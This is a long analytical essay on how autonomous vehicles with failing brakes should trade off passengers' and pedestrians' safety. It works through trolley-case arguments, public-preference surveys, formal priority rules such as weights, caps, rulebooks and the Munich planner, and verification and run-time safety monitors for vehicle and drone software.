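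The philosopher Philippa Foot's original trolley case is even closer to a vehicle breakdown. A trolley's brakes fail, and its driver can stay on a track with five workmen or steer onto one with a single workman. Foot thought the driver may steer towards the one because he will kill someone either way, so he should kill as few people as possible. The surgeon who takes one patient's organs to save five people could instead let the five die without killing anyone.

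A robotaxi company whose brakes have failed is arguably in the driver's position, since its machine will kill either the passengers or the pedestrians. If a boulder falls in front of a working taxi, the company would kill a pedestrian by swerving but only let its passenger die by braking. Foot's distinction between killing and letting die would therefore give a failing taxi more freedom than a working one to choose by the number of lives at stake. This is uncomfortable because the company is more to blame for failed brakes than for a falling boulder. That is one reason to keep the presumption against endangering people who were safe.

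Keeling's argument about relevance is stronger than his critics'. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* makes a similar point, that critics must show which difference between trolley cases and real crashes stops conclusions from carrying over, and that uncertainty alone doesn't. But the critics are right that trolley cases can't settle how to distribute small risks, as the example of one person at 1 in 2 against two at 1 in 3 shows. Nyholm later took a conciliatory view, arguing in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023) that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because explaining the differences makes clear what matters in real crashes.

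### Should public preferences bind designers?

"The Moral Machine Experiment" argued that ethicists' answers would be useless if citizens rejected them and refused to use driverless cars. That argument assumes that moral disagreement would keep people from using the cars, so the Korean experiment weakens it too. If buyers care mainly about accident risk and liability, designers have more freedom to follow the best moral argument.

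There is still a democratic argument for consulting the public, since these cars use public roads and endanger people who never buy one. But a survey isn't a vote, and its results depend on how researchers ask the questions. The Moral Machine made visitors choose between two groups of victims and didn't let them reject the choice. Paulo and two colleagues explain in an earlier chapter that each visitor judged 13 random dilemmas.

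*SimBench* (2025) reproduces a question in which a car's brakes suddenly fail. If the car stays on course, it kills a woman, a boy and a girl at a crossing. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman. Someone who spares the pedestrians may be favouring pedestrians or children, and a single answer doesn't show which. Researchers can separate the two preferences only by comparing many answers, and even then they can't tell how many respondents would have preferred the car to ignore age.

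Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman offered 102 people an impartial third option in dilemmas about a car with faulty brakes. Depending on the version, the car would stay on course, choose at random or alternate between victims. Participants picked the impartial option 68% of the time. They picked it most often when the choice was between a man and a woman (90%) and least often when it was between a child and an elderly person (41%). Staying on course got more support than choosing at random or alternating.

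Staying on course kills the people at the crossing in the Moral Machine question and the occupant in the boulder case, so a preference for it doesn't rank occupants against bystanders. If a designer adopted that preference as the public's choice, who died would depend on the layout of the road.

Collecting many such answers doesn't make them reliable. The Condorcet jury theorem says that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a large majority is very likely to be right. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* applies this to the Moral Machine, whose dilemmas are too complex and controversial to expect good judgement from most people.

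The philosopher John Harris objects more strongly. As Nyholm describes his view, society should settle matters of life and death through careful legal and moral deliberation instead of gut reactions to cartoons. Harris also opposes letting machines condemn particular people to death. His first point is persuasive, but his second doesn't remove the need for a rule, because a failing vehicle will endanger someone even if its designer agrees with him.

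Krügel and Uhl are more hopeful about public judgement. They argue that people who choose a rule calmly in advance may be fairer than drivers who have to save themselves in an emergency, and that software can hold them to that rule. They suggest training driving software on citizens' judgements from a popular vote. This would be more legitimate than a setting chosen secretly by a company, but a majority who use cars could still vote to shift danger onto a minority who walk.

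Other researchers would combine public and expert judgement, an approach that *Goodness behind a wheel* calls "hybrid". This is the more sensible course if the public gets the right information. A regulator could publish how many deaths and injuries each proposed setting would probably cause among passengers, drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and ask people which settings they could accept. Asking them whether a car should kill a grandmother or a child is little help in deciding which software a city should allow. The regulator could reject any setting that violated basic rights, however popular, and would have to explain publicly how it chose among the rest.

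## Ways to write the trade-off as a rule

A regulator can accept or reject a setting only after someone has written it in a form that software can apply. "Passengers and pedestrians matter equally" is too vague, because a planner could minimise either the sum of everyone's risk or the greatest risk that any one person faces, and the two formulas can send the same vehicle in different directions.

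Suppose a small shuttle carrying one passenger loses most of its braking on a slope above a crossing, where one pedestrian is walking. It has four possible manoeuvres. The figures give each person's chance of dying and are invented.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: scrape along a crash barrier | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| B: steer into a wall | 0.020 | 0.0009 | 0.0209 |
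| C: roll on over the crossing | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| D: turn into a narrow side street | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

No manoeuvre is best for both people. In the order C, D, A, B, each is safer for the pedestrian and less safe for the passenger than the one before.

### Four formulas, four answers

Let p(x) be the passenger's risk under manoeuvre x, and q(x) the pedestrian's.

| Rule | Formula | Choice |
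|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Minimise p(x) + w × q(x), here with w = 1 | C |
| Strict ranking, pedestrian first | Minimise q(x), and use p(x) only to break ties | B |
| Cap on the pedestrian's risk | Among manoeuvres with q(x) ≤ 0.002, minimise p(x) + q(x) | A |
| Worst-off rule | Minimise the larger of p(x) and q(x) | D |

Each of these rules has a serious moral argument behind it, and each sends the shuttle a different way. A strict ranking that puts the passenger first would lead to C, as equal weights would, so someone who saw the shuttle roll over the crossing couldn't tell which of the two its designer had used.

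### Strict ranking and tiny gains

Choosing the wall (B) over the barrier (A) lowers the pedestrian's risk of death by 0.0001 and raises the passenger's by 0.01. Over 10,000 such emergencies, this choice would save one pedestrian and kill 100 more passengers. A strict ranking that puts pedestrians first requires choosing the wall, and would still require it if the reduction in the pedestrian's risk were a thousand times smaller.

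*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives an abstract version of the problem. If lower scores are better, an option that scores 3.005 on the first rule and 100 on the second beats one that scores 3.006 and 2, because the difference of 0.001 on the first rule makes the second irrelevant.

Under a strict ranking, a lower-ranked interest affects the choice only when the options tie on the higher-ranked one. Calculated probabilities almost never tie exactly, so the lower-ranked interest hardly ever matters. This is acceptable if that interest is a parcel, but a passenger's life ranked in the same place would count for almost as little.

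### Weights as an exchange rate

In a weighted sum, w is the number of passengers' lives that count as much as one pedestrian's life. The barrier (A) and the crossing (C) tie when

0.010 + 0.001w = 0.002 + 0.008w

which gives w = 0.008/0.007, or about 1.14. Below that weight the shuttle rolls over the crossing, and above it the shuttle scrapes along the barrier. The wall (B) beats the barrier only if 0.0001w exceeds 0.01, so the weight has to be above 100.

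Any consistent way of choosing between A and C implies a weight above or below 1.14, even if the company never states one. Many people would dislike publishing such a number, because a company that set w at 1.2 would be declaring that five pedestrians count as much as six passengers. But publishing the weight would let the public object to it.

No weight w selects the side street (D), because it beats the barrier only if w is below 0.8 and beats the crossing only if w is above 2. Halder and colleagues describe this general limitation of weighted sums, which can't select some options even when no other option is better for everyone.

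One argument against D is that a random choice could give both people a lower risk. If the shuttle had a 40% chance of choosing the barrier and a 60% chance of choosing the crossing, each person's overall risk would be 0.0052, compared with 0.006 in the side street. But once the shuttle has chosen, one of them faces a risk of 0.008 or 0.010, and she could fairly object that her lower risk before the choice doesn't help her now. The worst-off rule makes sense for someone who judges fairness after the choice.

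A designer who wants a rule between the two can raise each risk to a power and add the results. Minimising p³ + q³ selects D, because cubing makes a large risk to one person count for more than two moderate risks. This rule is harder to explain to the public than a weight.

### When a cap permits nothing

A cap ignores differences below the limit. With a limit of 0.002, the barrier and the wall are both acceptable for the pedestrian, so the rule can choose the barrier, which is safer for the passenger.

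| Cap on the pedestrian's risk | Choice |
|---|---|
| 0.008 or more | C |
| From 0.001 up to 0.008 | A |
| From 0.0009 up to 0.001 | B |
| Below 0.0009 | None permitted |

The last row is a serious problem because a failing vehicle has to do something, so its software needs a second rule for when every option breaks the cap. It could choose the option that exceeds the cap by the least, which is the wall, but this brings back the flaw of strict ranking. Or it could drop the cap and minimise the total, which sends the shuttle over the crossing.

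If a regulator tightens the cap from 0.002 to 0.0005 to protect pedestrians, and the software drops the cap when no manoeuvre can meet it, the shuttle switches from the barrier to the crossing and the pedestrian's risk rises eightfold. This is likely to happen in a breakdown, so the fallback rule deserves as much scrutiny as the cap. A safer design sets several caps, such as 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005, and the software applies the tightest one that some manoeuvre can meet. Here that is 0.001, which permits both the wall and the barrier, so the shuttle takes the barrier because it has the lower total.

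### Tolerance bands

The usual fix for strict ranking is to treat small differences as ties. Halder and colleagues sort violations of each rule into intervals and compare only the intervals. They suggest that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h might be practically the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much worse. If intervals for the pedestrian's risk are 0.001 wide, the wall and the barrier both fall in the lowest one. The shuttle then compares the passenger's risk and takes the barrier.

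The intervals also make strict ranking easier to compute. The standard method solves one optimisation problem per rule, holding each result fixed while it works on the next. With a limited number of intervals, software can combine the ranks into one number and minimise that. The ranks combine in the same way that hundreds, tens and units make up a three-digit number.

However, a tiny difference in risk can still change the decision at the boundary between intervals. If the barrier's risk to the pedestrian were 0.00101 instead of 0.001, it would fall in the next interval and the shuttle would hit the wall after all. Intervals can also reverse the intended order of the rules. In one of Halder and colleagues' tests, with eight ranked rules and five intervals for each, the planner broke the second rule more than it had to, which let it satisfy the third. Over 10,000 random scenarios, more and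 finer intervals reduced this kind of error, but very fine intervals bring back the original sensitivity to tiny differences.

Measuring each gap directly, without fixed boundaries, creates a different problem. Suppose pedestrian risks within 0.0005 of each other count as tied, and the passenger's risk then decides:

| Option | Pedestrian | Passenger |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.0010 | 0.009 |
| Y | 0.0014 | 0.006 |
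| Z | 0.0018 | 0.003 |

Y beats X because they tie on risk to the pedestrian and Y is safer for the passenger. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z, because the difference in risk to the pedestrian is too large to count as a tie, so the comparisons form a cycle. Software can avoid the cycle by comparing each option only with the one that is safest for the pedestrian, which is X. It then chooses Y. But if X were unavailable, the same software would choose Z, so removing an option it would not have chosen changes its choice.

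A band works better on the total than on one person's risk. The planner gives everyone equal weight, treats totals within 0.0015 expected deaths of the lowest as tied, and chooses the tied option that is safest for people outside. For the shuttle, the crossing and the barrier are tied, and the planner chooses the barrier. The wall is excluded because its total is about twice as high. This rule applies the preference for bystanders in near-ties that the moral arguments supported, while adding at most 0.0015 expected deaths per emergency. Adding an option that the planner doesn't choose can still change its choice, but only among options whose totals are nearly equal.

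### Rulebooks

Planners also have to respect lane markings, speed limits, safe distances and other requirements. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy ordered such requirements by priority.

Each rule in Censi and colleagues' scheme gives every possible outcome a score, which is zero if the outcome complies and higher the worse the violation. A speed rule's score might be the time the car spends above the limit, and a collision rule's score might be the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies. These scores let software compare bad outcomes as well as good ones. The scheme treats no option as infeasible, because a car must still choose the least catastrophic outcome when all of them are terrible.

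A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of importance that may be incomplete. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a more important rule that y breaks more badly than x does. If the order is complete, this is the same as strict ranking. If two rules have equal rank, designers may merge them into a weighted sum.

Designers can also leave two rules unranked. In one example, a car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past it within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. The rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle above both keeping to the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle, so the car shouldn't stop. It doesn't rank the other two rules against each other, so the manufacturer may choose either way of passing.

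That freedom is sensible for rules about lane markings, but not for rules that protect lives. If a rulebook leaves the passenger's and the pedestrian's safety unranked, it ranks none of the shuttle's four manoeuvres above another, and adding less important rules doesn't change that. A regulator who published such a rulebook would leave the whole decision to the manufacturer. Censi and colleagues seem to agree that this would be wrong, since they want public regulation to settle the priorities on safety and liability.

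In one of their experiments, changing those priorities changed which lane the planner chose. They gave it false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed about 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake and made the crash slower. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

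The second rulebook accepts a faster crash to avoid blame. A better reason to stay in lane is that swerving may endanger someone who was driving properly. But a rule about fault also protects the company from lawsuits, so it can rank the company's financial interests above people's safety. A regulator should ask for separate rules on endangering other drivers and on liability, with liability ranked far below injury.

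### Breaking the least important rules first

Software performs minimum-violation planning when it follows a rulebook but can't satisfy every rule. Halder and colleagues illustrate this with a car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Their rules, from highest to lowest priority, are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in lane. The best of five paths leaves the lane to pass the vehicle and soon returns. A path that never leaves the lane ranks lower because it makes too little progress, and one that hits the vehicle ranks last.

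In their design, this planner takes over only after an ordinary planner, and possibly a program that repairs its plans, has failed to find a path that meets every rule. Because the new path breaks rules on purpose, they recommend that a safety operator or an automatic check approve it. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. The shuttle on the slope has no such manoeuvre and no time to wait for an operator, so someone has to approve the ranking in advance for failures like this.

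A planner can also break a rule because it doesn't plan far enough ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long lorry as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. If the software plans only a few seconds ahead, it detects no violation until the car is too close to the sign to get back into its lane. Similarly, if the shuttle planned only 20 metres ahead, it could roll past an escape lane, and then even a perfect ranking could only select a bad option.

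Long rulebooks are hard to order. In 2019 nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of tests for driving software, sorts its rules into groups from safety to passenger comfort but offers its rankings only as a baseline, because the right priorities depend on the driving situation.

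Details within a rank can matter too. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules, and its level for avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists also includes keeping clear of bike lanes. The car breaks the collision rule whenever it is within 0.625 metres of a person. This yes-or-no test is useful for keeping a distance, but it doesn't distinguish a slow pass at half a metre from a direct hit, so in an emergency the planner also needs a score for severity.

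### The Munich planner

Maximilian Geisslinger and two colleagues at the Technical University of Munich combined several of these formulas in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023). Their software generates many possible paths and calculates the risk to each road user on each path. Where possible, it discards paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, then picks the path with the lowest penalty score.

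The planner measures risk as expected harm, with severity on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm model uses American crash data and depends mainly on how much the collision changes each party's speed:

speed change of A = (mass of B / combined mass) × relative speed

In the earlier example of a car that hits a cyclist at 50 km/h and loses only about 3 km/h, this formula gives the cyclist a speed change of about 47 km/h. The model also uses separate curves for people with and without a vehicle around them.

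The cost of a path's risks has four terms:

- the average risk across all road users
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users
- the greatest possible harm to anyone, regardless of its probability
- a deduction for people who are responsible for the danger, which lowers the weight of their risk but never to zero

The shuttle shows how these terms interact when nobody is responsible and the other terms have equal weight. The greatest possible harm is death in every case, so the third term does not affect the choice. The average and the difference add up to 0.0145 for the barrier, 0.0296 for the wall, 0.011 for the crossing and 0.006 for the side street. The planner would choose the side street because the difference there is zero.

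The equality term can make the planner choose a manoeuvre that is worse for everyone. Suppose one manoeuvre gives the passenger and the pedestrian a risk of 0.0065 each, and another gives the passenger 0.006 and the pedestrian 0.001. The second is safer for both, but adding the average risk to the difference gives 0.0085 for the second and 0.0065 for the first, so the planner would pick the first. With two people, this can happen whenever the difference has more than half the weight of the average. At exactly half, the two terms add up to the larger of the two risks, which is the worst-off rule. A designer who wants fairness can avoid this problem by keeping the equality weight at or below that point.

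According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) argued in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The second point is certainly true of the average and the difference. The weights exist to settle such conflicts, so this isn't a fatal flaw, but it means that the planner's moral choices depend mostly on the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights open and want society to agree on them.

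They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios on city streets, country roads and motorways, some recorded from real traffic and some written to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users didn't react to the car, and gave the other principles equal weight. For comparison, they ran a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk.

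Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Other road users faced clearly less risk under the ethical planner. Pedestrians and cyclists benefited most, although they still faced more risk than people in vehicles. Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one. Harm in simulated crashes mostly followed the same pattern, but harm to other road users as a whole was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. The risk figures are stronger evidence because there were few crashes.

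These results suggest that protecting bystanders on ordinary trips adds little risk for occupants. They are less informative about breakdowns, because the planner's uncertainty comes only from predicting what other people will do, while the shuttle's planner must also account for uncertainty about its own brakes. As of 2023, the university TUM had validated the software only in simulation and planned to test it on the road with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

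### Later planners

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the Munich planner's average, equality and greatest-harm terms to train driving software by trial and error. Training rewards good driving while keeping the expected total ethical risk over time below a limit. They trained the software on real traffic recordings from Waymo and report that it posed less ethical risk than other versions while still driving well.

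Their training method shows how a cap and a weight are related. It multiplies the ethical cost by a weight, which it raises when the software exceeds the cap and lowers when the software is below it. For the shuttle, any pedestrian weight between 1.14 and 100 gives the same choice as a cap of 0.002. But the training cap applies to an average over many situations, so the software could meet it and still expose one pedestrian to a very high risk in a rare emergency.

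The reward also contains a ranking. The vehicle earns 25 points for reaching its destination, loses 10 for hitting another vehicle, and loses 15 for either hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or leaving the road. By the reward alone, hitting a pedestrian is no worse than leaving the road. The separate ethical cost is supposed to prevent that, so an inspector would have to examine both parts together.

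Tolksdorf and colleagues criticised the Munich planner for assessing risk only from the automated car's point of view. The criticism is fair about collision probability, since a driver who hasn't noticed the car faces a different danger from one who has, but less fair about severity, which the Munich harm model already estimates separately for each party.

Their planner can minimise its own risk (egoistic), the risk to others (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective). They ran 683 scenarios under seven settings, which varied how well other road users could predict the car. Compared with the egoistic rule, the collective rule raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic rule had the highest overall risk because it put so much risk on the car itself.

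This result resembles the example of the shuttle and the wall, but on a larger scale. Traffic as a whole became more dangerous when the rule counted only harm to bystanders. A rule that counted harm to everyone protected bystanders with a modest drawback. As in the Munich tests, the simulated road users didn't react, and none of the scenarios that Tolksdorf and colleagues describe in detail involves a failing car.

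### Where the vehicle's own loss enters

The formulas so far include only people. Adding the vehicle to a weighted sum takes one more term, which is the chance of losing it multiplied by its value expressed in lives.

Suppose a regulator sets the pedestrian weight at 1.5. The barrier then scores 0.0115 and the crossing 0.014, so the shuttle takes the barrier. If hitting the barrier would destroy the shuttle and rolling over the crossing would leave it undamaged, the shuttle takes the crossing instead once its loss counts for more than 0.0025 of a life, or one life per 400 shuttles. At the American government's figure of nearly $14 million per prevented death, a $300,000 shuttle counts for about 0.021 of a life, more than eight times that threshold. The rule would then raise the pedestrian's risk from 0.001 to 0.008 to save the shuttle, just as a small penalty for losing a drone can change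 its landing site.

Other rules handle the machine differently:

| Rule | Place of the vehicle's loss | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | Last, after all people | None for people, unless bands create ties |
| Cap on the pedestrian's risk | In the sum that follows the cap | The passenger can lose out to the machine |
| Worst-off rule | Only as a tie-breaker, since a machine isn't a person | None for people |
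| Munich planner | Left out of harm | Travel time and comfort can still compete with risk |

A strict ranking works well for putting people's safety ahead of damage to the vehicle. But if the rule groups similar risks to people into bands and treats options in the same band as tied, the choice between them can depend on damage to the vehicle even when one is safer for people. A sensible design would use bands only to compare risks to different people, and would consider damage to the vehicle only when the risks to people are exactly equal.

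The Munich planner scores paths on journey time and comfort as well as risk to people, as long as at least one path stays within the maximum acceptable risk. When none does, it scores them only on risk to people. This is the right order for a failing vehicle, but a high risk limit lets the planner keep weighing journey time against people's safety for longer.

### When the probabilities are wrong

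Every choice so far assumes that the shuttle's risk estimates are exact. The next table gives the smallest error in a single estimate that would change each rule's choice.

| Rule | Choice | Error that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | C | The passenger's risk at the barrier is just over 10% lower, which leads to A |
| Pedestrian first | B | The pedestrian's risk at the barrier is 10% lower, which leads to A |
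| Pedestrian cap of 0.002 | A | The passenger's risk at the wall is about 50% lower, which leads to B |
| Worst-off rule | D | The pedestrian's risk at the crossing is just over 25% lower, which leads to C |

Small errors in estimated risk can change the choice under either rule, but the resulting mistakes can do much more harm under strict ranking than under equal weights. When equal weights narrowly favour the wrong manoeuvre, the total risks are almost the same, so the mistake adds little harm. When strict ranking wrongly favours the wall over the barrier, the passenger's risk doubles because of an estimated difference of 1 in 10,000 in the pedestrian's risk. No planner could estimate that risk so precisely with failing brakes and a few seconds to decide.

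The cap is the steadiest rule here only because no manoeuvre is close to the limit. Whether the cap allows a manoeuvre also depends on how the software handles uncertainty. Suppose the barrier's risk to the pedestrian is probably 0.0005, but there is a 10% chance that it is 0.0055. The average is still 0.001, which meets the cap of 0.002. A rule that required 95% confidence of meeting the cap would forbid choosing the barrier.

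*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) builds this choice into the rulebook. It gives each rule its own measure of risk, such as the average or the worst case, and a threshold below which differences don't matter. A cap can then be written as a two-level rulebook whose top level scores only the excess over the threshold. Because the thresholds are fixed, preferences can't form a cycle.

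In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. It can keep its speed, slow gently, brake to a stop or move a metre sideways. Pedestrians may take slowing as an invitation to cross, so the chance that one steps out is 0.1% if the car keeps its speed, 1% if it slows gently and 2% if it brakes hard. The score for a collision is the square of the car's speed on impact.

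| Manoeuvre | Chance that someone steps out | Score if they do | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Move a metre sideways | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

On average, slowing gently is nearly eight times as dangerous as keeping speed, but in the worst case it is less dangerous, because the car would hit the person more slowly. If the rule allows a collision chance of 0.1%, the car should keep its speed, since that breaks no other rule. If the rule is stricter, the car should brake or move sideways, depending on whether it may go a metre outside its lane. The rules are ranked the same way in every case, with pedestrians at the top, so a regulator who sets only the ranking does not determine what the car will do.

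## How a priority rule can be checked

Once a regulator has chosen a ranking and written it as a formula, someone has to check whether vehicles follow it. The fault can lie in the rule itself, the software that applies it, or the information the software receives. The table shows how each fault could occur with the shuttle on the slope if a regulator wanted it to steer into the crash barrier.

| Question | How the shuttle could go wrong | Ways to check |
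|---|---|---|
| Is the rule exact? | The words "protect pedestrians" fit both the barrier and the wall | Work through test cases on paper |
| Does the decision software follow the rule? | A programming error swaps the passenger's risk with the pedestrian's | Formal proof, paired tests |
| Does the whole vehicle follow the rule? | A camera misses the pedestrian, so the crossing looks empty | Trusted monitors, fault injection, recorded data |

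A vehicle can pass the first two checks and still fail the last. The Cruise taxi's response suited the side impact its software had recorded, but not the actual crash.

### Proving what the software will choose

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has some property in every situation that a model of it allows, whereas a test shows only what the program does in one situation. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to a ranking of harms. In its design, ordinary control programs steer the vehicle, and a small program called a rational agent makes the high-level decisions, such as where to land. The agent bases these decisions on its stored information, technically called "beliefs".

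*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers, describes a prototype. In normal flight, the agent uses plans that already comply with the rules of the air. If it has no plan left, or the one it tried has failed, it gets new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the concerns it might violate, such as not colliding with people. Each concern has a numbered rank, and violating a higher-ranked concern is worse. To compare two plans, the agent counts the highest-ranked concerns each might violate and prefers the plan with fewer. If the counts are equal, it moves down a rank and counts again.

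In one example, a drone is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site. The planner offers three others:

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

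The agent first rejects the field with people. The road and the field with power lines tie at rank 4, but only the field has a concern at rank 3, so the agent lands on the road.

This strict ranking is very coarse because it depends only on whether a plan puts a concern at risk. A field with one walker in the far corner scores the same as a field full of schoolchildren. All four of the shuttle's manoeuvres put both people at some risk, so this agent would treat the manoeuvres as equally good.

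Dennis and colleagues ran their proof on a different emergency, in which another aircraft approaches the drone head-on. The drone turns right, as the rules of the air require, but the other aircraft keeps heading towards it. The agent can then turn left, which breaks a rule of the air, or return to base, which risks a midair collision. It can also make an emergency landing, which carries the same risk, as well as the risks of hitting something on the ground and breaking the low-flying rule.

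They used model checking, in which a program explores every state that the agent can reach. The intruder could appear or disappear at any point, and each plan could work or fail. One of the four properties they checked was

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate[φ₃, φ₄])

where φ₃ is hitting something on the ground, φ₄ is the more serious concern of hitting an aircraft, □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes". In words, the agent picks a plan that risks hitting something on the ground only if every other plan it hasn't tried risks that or a midair collision. All four properties held. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

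### What the proof leaves open

These properties are weaker than the ranking because they test the worst concern but not the tie-break. If the low-fuel agent had chosen the field with power lines instead of the road, equivalent properties would still have held, since both of the other sites had a concern at rank 4 or 5. Dennis and colleagues say that similar properties can establish that the agent always takes the best plan, but those properties have to be written first.

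The written rule can also contain errors. The paper's general ranking puts people first, then animals, then the drone, then property, so losing the drone is worse than damaging a roof. In the worked examples, however, the drone comes last. In another example, a drone's brakes fail on a runway, and the printed program lists the ranks in reverse order. An agent that followed this listing would roll straight towards an aircraft with people aboard. The listing is almost certainly a mistake, since the text says the agent turns left instead, but a check that took its ranking from the same listing would not have caught it.

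Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, argue that collecting stakeholders' values isn't enough to guarantee that a system is correct. They challenge other researchers to work out more systematically which properties such a system should have.

The proof's biggest assumption concerns perception. Dennis and colleagues claim only that the agent picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". In the prototype, the labels on each plan came from stand-in planners that the researchers wrote for each example. If trees hide a cyclist on a road the drone believes is empty, the drone may kill her without violating any proven property. Fisher explains in a set of slides that verifying the agent establishes "what it tries to do" and why, rather than what the system does.

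*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) extended the approach to a "governor" that predicts the results of each option and discards the worse ones. The system being checked now includes prediction, but a correct program can still make a wrong prediction from bad data.

Such a proof is still useful because it rules out a whole class of programming errors with little effort, and after a crash, investigators could concentrate on what the software had detected. The method would be much harder to apply to a planner that compares thousands of paths by probability, and Dennis and colleagues leave open how well it scales.

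### A simple monitor over complex software

Much driving and flying software is too complex to prove correct, and testing alone is impractical. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) cites an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous control system may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. Run-time assurance avoids this by using a simpler program, which engineers can verify, to supervise the complex software.

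The standards body ASTM covers the method for aircraft in F3269, first published in 2017. The 2021 revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, presents it as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at the design stage. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe the main parts in *ASTM F3269*. A safety monitor tracks the aircraft or its complex software. If either exceeds a set limit, a switch transfers control to a recovery function, such as a simple autopilot or a parachute. Engineers must build these parts to the standard the complex software would otherwise have had to meet.

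For every condition in which the complex software operates, the designer needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or forbid flight in that condition.

The monitor also has to act early enough. Suppose the drone from the containment example, which drifts about 190 metres under its parachute, flies towards a town at 20 metres per second with the wind behind it. If the monitor takes a second to react, it has to trigger at least 210 metres before the first houses. A monitor programmed to trigger only at the edge of town would drop the drone on the people it was meant to protect, even if it worked as programmed.

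The German Aerospace Center used this kind of monitor to enforce containment in a study of low-flying cargo aircraft. An inspector can check the containment rule without understanding the rest of the software.

Run-time assurance works less well once a vehicle has begun to fail, because it depends on having a safe recovery function. The shuttle on the slope has no such function, because all four of its possible manoeuvres are dangerous. A monitor could still block the worst of them, but only if someone had already ranked them.

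### When several monitors disagree

An aircraft may have separate monitors for the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. F3269 requires a clear logic for choosing between them but doesn't prescribe one. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on the problem.

NASA's answer grew out of its work on fighter jets. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, steers it away and returns control to the pilot. NASA says it has saved 11 F-16 pilots. Its requirements, in strict order of priority, are to do no harm, not to impede the pilot and to avoid hitting the ground. According to the FAA VAIL project, the system does nothing unless it can establish that the danger is real and that taking over would help. Needless takeovers could distract or disorient a pilot.

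That order makes sense with a capable pilot aboard, because the pilot keeps control if the monitors don't act. On a failing uncrewed aircraft, faulty software may be in control, so the monitors need to act on weaker evidence than a fighter's monitors do, especially if they can bring the aircraft down on empty ground.

NASA's later system, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), coordinates several monitors. Mark Skoog, who led the work, explained it in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). Each monitor calculates what will happen if it doesn't get control, and a component called the "moral compass" gives control to the monitor that reports the worst consequence. The weights for these consequences come from separate "rules of behavior", which a regulator could write and which could change when the aircraft flew from open country into a city. Skoog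 stressed that NASA's design doesn't set the weights.

In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog list two decisions for the moral compass and its rules: when safety should outrank the mission, and when human life should outrank the vehicle. They prefer several simple monitors to one "mother of all" monitor because they are more robust and easier to verify. One of the simple monitors handles forced landings.

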